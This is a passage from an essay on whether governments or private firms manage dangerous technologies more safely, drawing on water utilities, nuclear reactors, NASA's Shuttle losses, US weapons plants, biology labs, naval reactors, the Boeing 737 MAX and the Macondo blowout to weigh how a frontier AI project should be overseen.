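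Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities. The federal government owned only 15 of the power plants. The record of local utilities is therefore weak evidence of how a national government would run a secret or strategically important project.

### Why governments struggle to punish governments

Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by how hard it is for an operator to obey a rule and for a regulator to enforce one. Suppose a waterworks needs an expensive new filter. A private company can usually recover the cost from its customers, if necessary by applying to its price regulator. The manager of a town's waterworks who needs the same filter has to persuade politicians to raise water rates, and voters can punish those politicians for the increase.

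If the public manager puts off buying the filter, the regulator has few good options. A fine on the town's waterworks is paid by the residents the regulator is trying to protect. The regulator can't close the only waterworks in town, just as the EPA couldn't realistically threaten to shut down the US Navy. A regulator may also sympathise with fellow public servants, or depend on the services of the agency it regulates.

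An agency that does face a penalty can appeal to its political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, wanted to build the Tellico Dam, but two environmental laws stood in its way. It lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, then obtained an exemption from Congress. Regulators have less reason to act against an agency if they expect the legislature to undo a win in court.

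In 1977, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal warned that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and suggested that people who wanted stronger regulation might have to leave day-to-day management in private hands. If they were right, a government that takes over a dangerous industry may gain control of its operations but weaken the outside checks on them.

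The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the gap in violations. Of the three enforcement gaps in the table, only the one for fines was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still count the water result as support because their data cover nearly every utility. But the result could still be due to chance, since a few different decisions in those years could have changed it.

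They also argue that companies fear losing customers and investors if they break the law. This can't explain much in the water industry, where households can't switch to another supplier. *Effectiveness of public versus private ownership* describes the industry as a natural monopoly that new competitors can hardly enter. The political difficulty of raising money is therefore the more convincing part of the explanation for water.

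The mechanism should be strongest where a state regulator confronts the federal government, but the sample contains few such cases. They matter in practice because the federal government has more than 700 military bases within the country, according to *When Uncle Sam Spills* (Staeheli, 2022), a law-review guide for state regulators who want to take action against the government over water pollution.

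The case for privatisation is not simple. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warns that selling public services can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. He accepts privatisation as one possible solution among others. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, list it alongside subsidies to help agencies comply, stronger political leadership within agencies and changes to regulators' own incentives. Their research also gives reason for caution, because it compares public with private waterworks and doesn't show what happens to a waterworks when a town sells it.

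### Whether enforcement changes behaviour

A newer study of water pollution found that enforcement changed agencies' behaviour more than companies', the reverse of what we would expect if penalties hurt agencies less. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises the study, which the economists Dietrich Earnhart of Kansas and Sarah Jacobson of Williams College published with Springer Nature in or around 2024. They used monthly records under the Clean Water Act from September 1997 to January 2016, covering 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states.

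Earnhart and Jacobson found that a government facility committed fewer violations after regulators took enforcement action against it. They found no significant effect on private facilities, and suggest the penalties may have been too weak to change how companies behaved.

Other explanations are possible. The sample had fewer than half as many private facilities as public ones, so an effect of the same size would have been harder to detect. Companies may also respond to the threat of punishment before they are penalized, in which case an actual penalty has little further effect. The study is therefore better evidence that enforcement works on governments than that it fails on companies.

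Earnhart and Jacobson's study also complicates the claim that regulators go easy on governments. They divided the government facilities into 1,346 municipal sewage plants and 441 others, such as public hospitals and power plants. The sewage plants exceeded their pollution limits more often than private facilities did, but regulators also took action against them more often. The other government facilities exceeded their limits less often than private ones, and regulators paid them less attention.

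The sewage plants may have a harder job. Their managers can't refuse the sewage a city sends them, and Earnhart and Jacobson conclude that forces beyond managers' control affect these violations. The same plants did better than private facilities on reporting. Konisky and Teodoro found the opposite at waterworks, where public utilities did worst on paperwork.

These two studies cover different laws and kinds of facility, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they make it hard to believe that public ownership has one fixed effect on how well an operator follows rules. They also make reluctance to penalize public operators look more harmful, because a regulator that spares one may be giving up a penalty that would have worked.

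### Reactors that changed hands

From the late 1990s, parts of the United States opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, using difference-in-differences, and found that safety improved after the sales.

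The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman calls the estimates noisy because such events are rare.

This result is evidence about market incentives and shows very little about state ownership, because most of the reactors passed from one group of private shareholders to another. The main change was in how their owners earned money. The paper's abstract calls the sellers "price-regulated public utilities", but in American usage a public utility is a business that supplies the public with an essential service, and it often has private shareholders. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (Karney, 2019) defines the sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers.

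Before utilities sold their reactors to independent producers, regulators set the utilities' prices to cover costs plus a return, so an idle reactor had a limited effect on profits. An independent producer earns money only from the power it sells. Since a reactor costs much less to run than the coal and gas plants it competes with, most of the price of each extra unit of electricity is profit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $50 a megawatt-hour and spends $10 to produce it. Each day of shutdown costs the owner $960,000, and a thirty-day shutdown costs about $29 million. If repairing a worn pump for $5 million removed a one-in-four chance of such a shutdown, the expected saving of about $7 million would exceed the cost of the repair, so even an owner with no concern for the neighbours would have a financial reason to make it.

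Output at the sold plants rose by 10 percentage points, according to work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that Hausman cites. Because the reactors ran more, there were more opportunities for something to go wrong, so a fall in incidents would be even more impressive.

But profit protects the public only up to a point. If the worst accident would do $100 billion of damage and the owner could lose at most $2 billion, the owner has a financial reason to consider only a fiftieth of the harm. Hausman therefore insists that nuclear plants always need strict regulation. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can shut unsafe plants, because without one an owner could keep selling power from a dangerous plant. She also warns that an owner might skip repairs on a plant close to retirement, because there is little future profit to protect.

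The $960,000 a day that rewards an owner for preventing faults also gives the owner a reason to keep the plant running when an instrument shows something odd. A count of unplanned shutdowns therefore can't fully distinguish good maintenance from a greater willingness to take that risk, although the falls in fires and radiation exposure make good maintenance the more likely explanation.

The safety improvement itself is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns, a primary measure of reactor safety. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was consistently insignificant when they excluded 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008.

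Hausman (2019) responded to these issues in *Comment*, published in the same volume of the journal. If the finding that safety improved does depend on two years of data, it is fragile. But Lei and Tsai do not report that safety got worse, as critics of the sales had feared it would. Their statistically insignificant result can't rule out a small deterioration, though. The rise in output is better established than the rise in safety because Karney replicated it.

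### How far these results apply to frontier AI

The industries in these studies are mature, and engineers know most of the ways a waterworks or a reactor can fail. Permits state how much of a pollutant a plant may release, and violations are frequent enough to count. The water utilities each averaged 0.69 monitoring violations a year. Frontier AI has no equivalent of a discharge permit, and researchers would have only a handful of labs to study instead of thousands of similar facilities.

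Small violations are useful evidence only if they tend to accompany large dangers. Even for reactors, Hausman had to assume that her measures rose and fell with the risk of disaster, which nobody can observe directly. That assumption is reasonable for reactors because emergency shutdowns and fires are known ways for a serious accident to begin. Nobody has established which minor incidents at an AI lab, if any, would come before a catastrophe.

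The market incentive that may have helped reactor safety would probably be weaker at AI labs. A serious fault usually stops a reactor from earning money, while a lab can often keep selling a faulty model. The export-control order against Anthropic did interrupt a lab's sales, but no American safety regulator routinely shuts down unsafe models the way one can shut down unsafe reactors. Hausman's warning about plants near retirement may also apply to a lab that is short of money or afraid of falling behind, since such a lab has less reason to protect profits it doubts it will earn.

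The difficulty of punishing governments is more likely to carry over to AI, because it comes from politics and depends little on the technology. If the state ran a frontier AI project that its armed forces relied on, the overseer would face much the same problem as the EPA does with the Navy. A fine would only move public money around, a threat to close the project would not be credible, and its managers could appeal to the legislators who had paid for it. If a contractor ran the project, the government could at least dismiss the contractor, but it would have to be more willing to do so than the Energy Department has been with some of its laboratories.

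## The record of public agencies

A state AI project would be more like a large national programme that is secret, prestigious or both than like a local waterworks. Five such programmes have long public records. Four are notorious for their failures, and the fifth, the US Navy's reactor programme, is the usual example of a government handling a dangerous technology well. All five are well known because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often agencies fail.

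### NASA

NASA, the US space agency, flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, each with seven astronauts aboard. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, after hot gas escaped through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch.

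Engineers at the company that built the boosters had argued against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, showed that engineers and managers disagreed about risk throughout NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

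The Shuttle program lost two vehicles in 135 flights, which strongly supports the engineers' estimate of the risk over the managers'. The chance of losing two or more would have been about 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

The managers also had better evidence available. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle carried one, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

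NASA's rules for approving engine parts had also become looser. Originally, an engine could be approved for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. Inspectors then found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin, and some later tests produced cracks at 1,150. Officials could still say that no engine had failed, because they now counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely. Feynman described the accident in The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* as the last in a sequence with "warning after warning after warning".

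After the *Challenger* disaster, NASA redesigned the seals and set up a safety office at its headquarters. But Congress's auditors found in 1990 that safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were checking. In 1996 NASA began handing most Shuttle operations to a single contractor, and it cut tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. A review team warned in 1999 that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk. In 2002 a task force told NASA that the agency had no truly independent safety body with the authority to stop a mission.

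NASA's leaders had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the Shuttle's fuel tank and struck a booster. Managers had formally classed every earlier loss of foam from that spot as an anomaly, but this time they logged it as a task to finish after the next launch. Three months later foam from the same spot hit *Columbia*. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers decided pictures were unnecessary. The manager in charge of the mission mostly asked what the strike would mean for the next flight.

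The *Columbia* investigators concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the *Challenger* accident. Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on both inquiries, heard "echoes" of the first in the second. FlightGlobal's Warwick reported that the board blamed the accident on the loss of NASA's system of checks and balances, called for an independent engineering authority, and made 15 of its 29 recommendations conditions for flying again. The board had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years.

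The worst mark on NASA's record is that it repeated the failure behind the Challenger accident when it lost Columbia, despite 87 successful flights, new leaders and a famous accident report in between. New leaders and published lessons were not enough while the programme's managers controlled both the schedule and the safety decisions. NASA grounded the fleet again after Columbia. The first flight back, in 2005, also shed a large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. The shuttle then flew until 2011 without losing another crew.

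NASA made a milder version of the same mistake in 2024. It had paid Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the Space Station, and it badly wanted both companies' spacecraft to work. Boeing's Starliner lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station with two astronauts aboard, but the crew regained control and docked. The mission was planned for one or two weeks but lasted 93 days, ending when NASA brought the spacecraft home empty. The astronauts returned with SpaceX in March 2025.

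NASA (2026) released an independent team's report on the crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, admitted that the goal of having two providers of crew transport had influenced engineering and operational decisions. In a letter to staff quoted in The Space Review, he said the failures of leadership and decision-making were more troubling than those of the hardware. Scientific American reported that some people outside the core team felt excluded and thought astronaut safety had been less central than it could have been. In a statement carried by SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, Boeing claimed substantial progress on the technical faults and significant changes in its culture.

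NASA deserves some credit for sending Starliner home empty, even though doing so embarrassed both the agency and its contractor. It had not made the cautious choice in 1986 or 2003. But NASA took about twenty months after the launch to classify the flight correctly, and the administrator who did so was describing decisions made before he arrived.

### The nuclear weapons complex

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which already ran the bomb programme, also had to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and regulate its safety. These jobs conflict, because strict safety rules make nuclear power more expensive and can draw public attention to its dangers. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of civilian reactors, and a separate agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

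The split mostly excluded the weapons plants, so the agency that needed plutonium for bombs still decided how safe the plants making it had to be.

Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium from 1944 until the late 1980s, first under the chemical company DuPont and later under other contractors. In a secret experiment in December 1949, its operators deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding country. People who lived downwind did not find out until the government made thousands of pages of records public in 1986.

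The waste was a larger problem. Hanford's operators put highly radioactive liquids in underground tanks as a temporary measure, and the government believes that dozens of the tanks have leaked. The 177 tanks hold about 55 million gallons of hazardous and radioactive waste, according to *Hanford Cleanup*, a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Energy Department's latest estimate is that finishing the cleanup will cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active work continuing until 2086.

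That is nearly a century after production stopped. The department is still unsure what the job will cost, and its highest estimate is $225 billion more than its lowest, or about 1.6 times as much. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* treats the department's expected cleanup costs and its project management as high-risk, and notes that the expected costs have grown greatly over several decades. The people who ordered the plutonium never had to find this money, and an agency can leave later taxpayers to pay for its carelessness without anyone voting for it.

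The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, began making plutonium bomb cores in 1952 and had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. After the second fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a nearby research centre, wanted the soil outside the fence tested. The Atomic Energy Commission would not do it, so he and his colleagues took samples themselves and found plutonium. The commission confirmed the result but said most of the plutonium had come from leaking drums of waste oil rather than the fire. The neighbours hadn't known about the leak.

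In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant, which the Energy Department owned, to search for evidence of crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental offences and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors brought no charges against the Energy Department or its staff, even though the department was supposed to oversee the plant.

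Congress had already lost patience with the energy department's oversight of itself. In 1988, two years after the Chernobyl disaster drew attention to America's ageing weapons reactors, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's experts can inspect the weapons plants and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in public, but the board cannot itself fine anyone or close a plant.

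The board made it much harder for the department to quietly ignore a problem, although the department can still reject its advice. A new energy secretary, James Watkins, also sent teams of inspectors to the plants in 1989 and published what they found. Rocky Flats never resumed making bomb cores, and contractors finished the main cleanup there in 2005 at a cost of about $7 billion. The department does sometimes finish such jobs, then, although Hanford shows that it can't be relied on to do so.

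### Government biology laboratories

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) studies dangerous pathogens and helps enforce the rules for other American laboratories that handle them. In June 2014 it disclosed that one of its laboratories in Atlanta had sent live anthrax bacteria to colleagues who believed the samples were dead. The mistake put dozens of staff at risk, though none fell ill.

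Two more lapses came to light within weeks. A CDC influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a deadly one and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Scientists there noticed in May and told the CDC laboratory, but the CDC's senior managers did not hear about it for about six weeks. Then government scientists clearing a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of the virus was still alive. The vials were outside the only two laboratories in the world that may keep smallpox under international agreement.

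The CDC had warnings before the 2014 incident. The same anthrax laboratory had sent out live bacteria by mistake in 2006, and auditors had complained for years that no single body oversaw the country's high-security laboratories. The CDC's own inquiry into the 2014 incident found that the scientists had worked without a written plan approved by senior staff.

The CDC's director closed both laboratories, halted shipments from all the agency's high-security laboratories and brought in outside experts. The experts reported in 2015 that CDC leaders' commitment to safety had been inconsistent. In October 2014 the White House also paused funding for some research that could make influenza and similar viruses more dangerous.

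The CDC accepted the disruption of stopping shipments across the whole agency, although nobody had been hurt. The six-week delay is more worrying, because it shows that one of the agency's laboratories could learn of a problem and not pass it on. Other agencies were no better at learning from such problems. In 2015 the Army discovered that one of its own sites had spent more than a decade shipping live anthrax that was supposed to be dead.

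The Soviet Union covered up a far worse accident. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet leaders could not explain the accident without admitting to a biological weapons programme, and the country had signed a treaty banning such weapons. They blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. As late as 1988, Soviet officials were presenting the meat story to scientists in the United States.

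Two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples from the victims. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the accident, admitted that the military was responsible. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

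No public inquiry has established why the spores escaped. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, later wrote that one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next had started work without it, but he was repeating what others had told him. If he is right, a proper inquiry could have found the cause in days. The programme kept growing through the 1980s with no outside scrutiny, and in 1985 its official record showed no accidents.

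### The naval reactor programme

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955. By 2003 it had operated them for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and it has disclosed none since. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which designs, supplies and oversees the reactors, reports a total of more than 7,600 reactor-years by the end of 2024, with 97 reactors in operation.

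The Navy's record of 7,600 reactor-years without a reactor accident is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the Navy runs reactors more safely than commercial operators do. American commercial reactors have had one partial meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would still have had about a 22% chance of getting through 7,600 reactor-years without an accident.

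"Reactor accident" is also a narrow category. The Navy lost the nuclear submarine *Thresher* in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Its investigators thought a burst pipe had probably flooded the engine room and led to a reactor shutdown, which left the submarine without the power to climb. The reactor did not melt or leak, so the sinking doesn't count as a reactor accident, although a loss of reactor power may have helped to kill the crew. The Navy lost a second nuclear submarine, *Scorpion*, in 1968. Within two months of the *Thresher* disaster, the Navy set up a separate programme to certify that submarines could survive flooding, and investigators later praised it as a model.

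Most accounts credit the reactor record to habits that Admiral Hyman Rickover established. He ran the programme for more than 33 years, chose its officers himself and insisted that operators understand why each procedure worked. Recruits still spend 24 weeks on theory and another 24 training under supervision on a working reactor, then must qualify again on their own ship. Every officer must pass an examination set by headquarters, and prospective commanders of nuclear-powered ships must take a further course there.

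Rickover's successors have kept much of this. The current director, Admiral William Houston, told senators that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026). The director's term is eight years, long enough to live with the consequences of most decisions, while most heads of civilian agencies leave within a few years. Not every director completes the term; Admiral John Richardson served only from 2012 to 2015.

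The Navy's handling of technical authority best explains its contrast with NASA. Engineers at the Navy's reactor headquarters control the technical requirements, and a manager worried about a ship's budget or sailing date can't waive them. Shuttle managers had to balance cost, schedule and safety themselves and could grant exceptions.

The programme's leaders also ask for dissent. If nobody offers a minority opinion, managers must look for the weaknesses in a proposal themselves. Contractors put their recommendations in formal written reports that other experts have reviewed, whereas NASA engineers often relied on slide presentations. From 1996 the programme taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA itself had no comparable course before the *Columbia* accident.

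These habits have not prevented misconduct. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped required checks of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records, a direct failure of the discipline the programme is famous for. In 2014 it uncovered a cheating ring that had gone on for years at one of its nuclear training sites, and expelled dozens of sailors. In both cases, though, the Navy found the problem, announced it and punished those involved.

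### Whether others could copy it

The Navy may have succeeded because of advantages that few other institutions have, such as a simple machine, a workforce that can't easily leave and secrecy that shields its engineers from political interference. Two comparisons help to test this.

The US Army ran its own small reactors in the same period, with military crews and under the same Atomic Energy Commission. In January 1961 one of them, an experimental reactor in Idaho called SL-1, exploded after an operator pulled a control rod too far out, killing all three men on duty. The reactor's design made it possible to set off the reaction by moving a single rod. The Soviet navy, which was even more secretive than the American one and had an equally captive workforce, had a series of fatal reactor accidents, including one on the submarine K-19 in 1961 and one during a refuelling in 1985 that killed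 ten people.

Secrecy and military discipline alone therefore can't explain the U.S. Navy's record. The comparisons with the Army and the Soviet navy make it more likely that Rickover's methods contributed to it, but they don't prove it, because the reactors also differed in design.

A stronger objection is that naval reactors have a stable design. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes its reactors as small, fairly uncomplicated and inherently stable, so they can cope with changes in operation before anyone has to act. The program tried a liquid-metal reactor on one submarine in the 1950s, then went back to pressurised water and has used that basic design in every ship since. Engineers have had about seventy years to learn how one type of reactor fails, and they test new versions on land before sending them to sea.

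Rickover deserves credit for choosing a forgiving design, which was a safety decision. But an institution can copy that decision only if a forgiving design exists and the institution can keep using it. Nobody yet knows how to build a frontier AI model whose behaviour is stable in the way a naval reactor's is.

The workforce would also be hard to reproduce. Sailors can't leave mid-enlistment to work for a rival, but the programme's civilian experts can, and Houston told the senators that it was becoming increasingly difficult to compete for them. The programme also costs a lot for a mature technology. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $2.4 billion for a single year, which covers only the department's part of the work.

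The programme also relies on private companies. Private shipyards build all its ships, and a contractor runs its government-owned laboratories, but the state kept the expertise to judge their work. Headquarters engineers set the specifications, and their representatives monitor the work at the laboratories and shipyards. NASA, by contrast, handed inspection to its contractor in the 1990s and lost many of the engineers who could have challenged the contractor's work.

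A civilian agency or a company could copy the long tenure, the demanding training, the obligation to look for dissent and the technical authority that schedule managers can't overrule. These practices would probably help even where the technology is less forgiving. But Rickover's career also shows how much depends on individuals. While he was getting the first nuclear submarine to sea, in under seven years, he was responsible for both its schedule and its safety, so keeping the two separate depended mainly on his own judgement. In 1985 the navy secretary censured him for accepting years of gifts from a contractor whose work he had overseen.

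### Self-judgement, secrecy and deadlines

| Programme | Who judged its safety? | How secret was it? | What was the pressure to hurry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Managers who also answered for the schedule | Mostly open | Launch targets |
| US weapons plants | The agency that needed the plutonium | Very | The arms race |
| US biology laboratories | Agencies that ran similar laboratories themselves | Partly | None obvious |
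| Soviet biological weapons | The military | Almost completely | The arms race |
| Naval reactors | The programme's own headquarters | Very | Cold War demand for submarines |

Every programme in the table, including the successful one, largely judged itself. The Department of Energy has the naval programme write and enforce its own safety rules, and Congress excluded the programme from oversight by the safety board it created for the weapons plants. Self-judgement is therefore dangerous, but a programme can succeed despite it. It did the most damage when the people judging the danger would also have to answer for a delay. The naval programme avoided some of this damage by not letting managers who had ships to deliver grant waivers.

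Deadlines help explain why managers at NASA did not heed warnings. The engineers who worried about the seals and the foam could speak to them, but the managers had already committed to a date. The weapons plants worked under a looser deadline for forty years, which let each generation of officials leave the waste to the next. Nobody was rushing the biology laboratories, however, and their failures look more like ordinary carelessness in places where mistakes had rarely hurt anyone.

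Secrecy had less effect on whether accidents happened than on how long the harm continued. Two Shuttles broke up in public view, and investigators explained both accidents within months. People downwind of Hanford waited more than 36 years to learn about the iodine releases, and families in Sverdlovsk waited 13 years for the truth about the anthrax leak. In several of these cases, the evidence came from people the agency did not control: a chemist with soil samples, scientists at another department's laboratory, or pathologists who hid tissue from the KGB.

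A government AI project that began as a secret race against China would have all three weaknesses from the start. It could adopt the Navy's separate technical authority and long-serving directors, but secrecy would exclude most of the kinds of outsiders who caught the failures elsewhere. The project would need to replace them with security-cleared inspectors who report to someone other than its managers and can stop the work. None of the four failed programmes had such inspectors when they were needed.

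## The record of large companies

A company that mishandles a dangerous technology can lose customers and market value, and sometimes goes out of business. That threat ought to make it careful, but whether it does depends on how soon the losses would come and who else would share them. The famous cases show how companies responded to warnings but, as with the agencies, not how often companies fail.

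### Boeing's 737 MAX

In 2011 Airbus was winning orders for the A320neo, a short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on the 737, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. The new engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on the reading from a single sensor, although the plane carried two.

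In October 2018 a false reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane dived into the sea. The same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The fullest public account of the design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

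In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In March 2016, Boeing's managers gave MCAS more power over the tail at low speed. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the change agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

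The FAA missed much of this because it delegated certification work to Boeing employees who acted as its authorised representatives. At least four of them knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another asked colleagues in 2015 whether one failed sensor could set off MCAS, but Boeing did not change the design. In an internal survey the next year, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

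Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is harsh, but its most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes. The staff also concede that some of these failures to disclose information broke no FAA rule. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with regulations. If so, that would suggest the regulations were inadequate.

Managers had strong personal reasons to stay on schedule. They kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with stock options after the plane's first flight. In June 2018 a factory supervisor, Ed Pierson, warned the 737's general manager that rushed production was endangering quality, but Boeing continued to increase output. Pierson testified that when he said the military would have halted production, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making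 organisation.

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that about 15 more of the planes could crash over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency still let them fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

The grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States, and by January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion. The company had been worth over $200 billion, so it could afford the cost, and its shareholders would have gained from almost any amount of extra work on the MCAS flight-control software. But the costs came about seven years after the earliest decisions, and the managers who made those decisions faced a more immediate threat from delays than from safety problems.

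The courts added little to the cost. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had taken out four bolts during a repair and never put them back. The agreement had two days left to run when the panel blew out, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy post by the lawyer for the crash victims' families.

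Prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. Under President Trump, the Justice Department then dropped its demand for a guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, saying he had no power to refuse. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely, and Boeing's lawyer told the court that the company had taken "extraordinary steps" to improve.

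The deal cost Boeing about $1.1 billion. This consisted of a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for Boeing to spend on its own safety, quality and compliance, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters report. The families' share comes to about $1.3 million for each person killed, but a federal jury awarded one Ethiopian Airlines victim's family $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

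In September 2025 the FAA also proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, far less than the price of one aircraft. Its complaints included the blown-out panel and interfering with safety officials' independence, so the conflict of interest behind MCAS remained after two crashes and a criminal charge.

### BP and its contractors at Macondo

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 workers and released about 4 million barrels of oil. BP held the lease and designed the well. Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of the crew, and Halliburton provided the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well.

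The cement failed to seal the well. The crew tested it by lowering the pressure in the well to see whether oil or gas came in, and the readings showed a leak, but BP's and Transocean's people convinced themselves that the cement was holding. They then removed the heavy drilling mud that was keeping the oil down, and oil and gas flowed up the well for almost an hour before anyone noticed. A set of valves on the seabed, the last defence, failed to close off the well.

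*Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011) presents the findings of the presidential commission the two men led. They traced most of the mistakes to poor management at all three companies, and concluded that many of the decisions that raised the risk had saved time and money, "whether purposeful or not". No federal rule specified how to carry out the pressure test or what counted as passing. The regulator also collected the government's revenue from offshore drilling, and for years it had put that revenue and quick permits ahead of safety.

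With three companies on one well, each could assume that another was handling the danger. The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP and Transocean both had policies for managing major risks but that neither made sure anyone applied them at Macondo. BP had built a stronger risk system after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, but had not fully extended it to this well. In 2008 it drew up a plan to divide responsibility for hazards between itself and its drilling contractors, but the Chemical Safety Board says BP never put the plan into effect. Four years after the blowout, a federal judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

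Both companies had good safety statistics, but these counted slips, falls and crushed fingers. The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work, and company executives were aboard on the day of the explosion, partly to congratulate the crew. Measures that prevent these injuries, such as handrails and gloves, have almost no effect on the chance of a blowout, so a company that watches only its injury rate can improve it every year while its control of the well gets worse.

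Transocean's bonuses depended on these measures. In 2010 the company gave itself a score of zero for recorded injuries, but top managers still received a safety bonus for its score on a second measure, how severe incidents could have been, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012). Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety.

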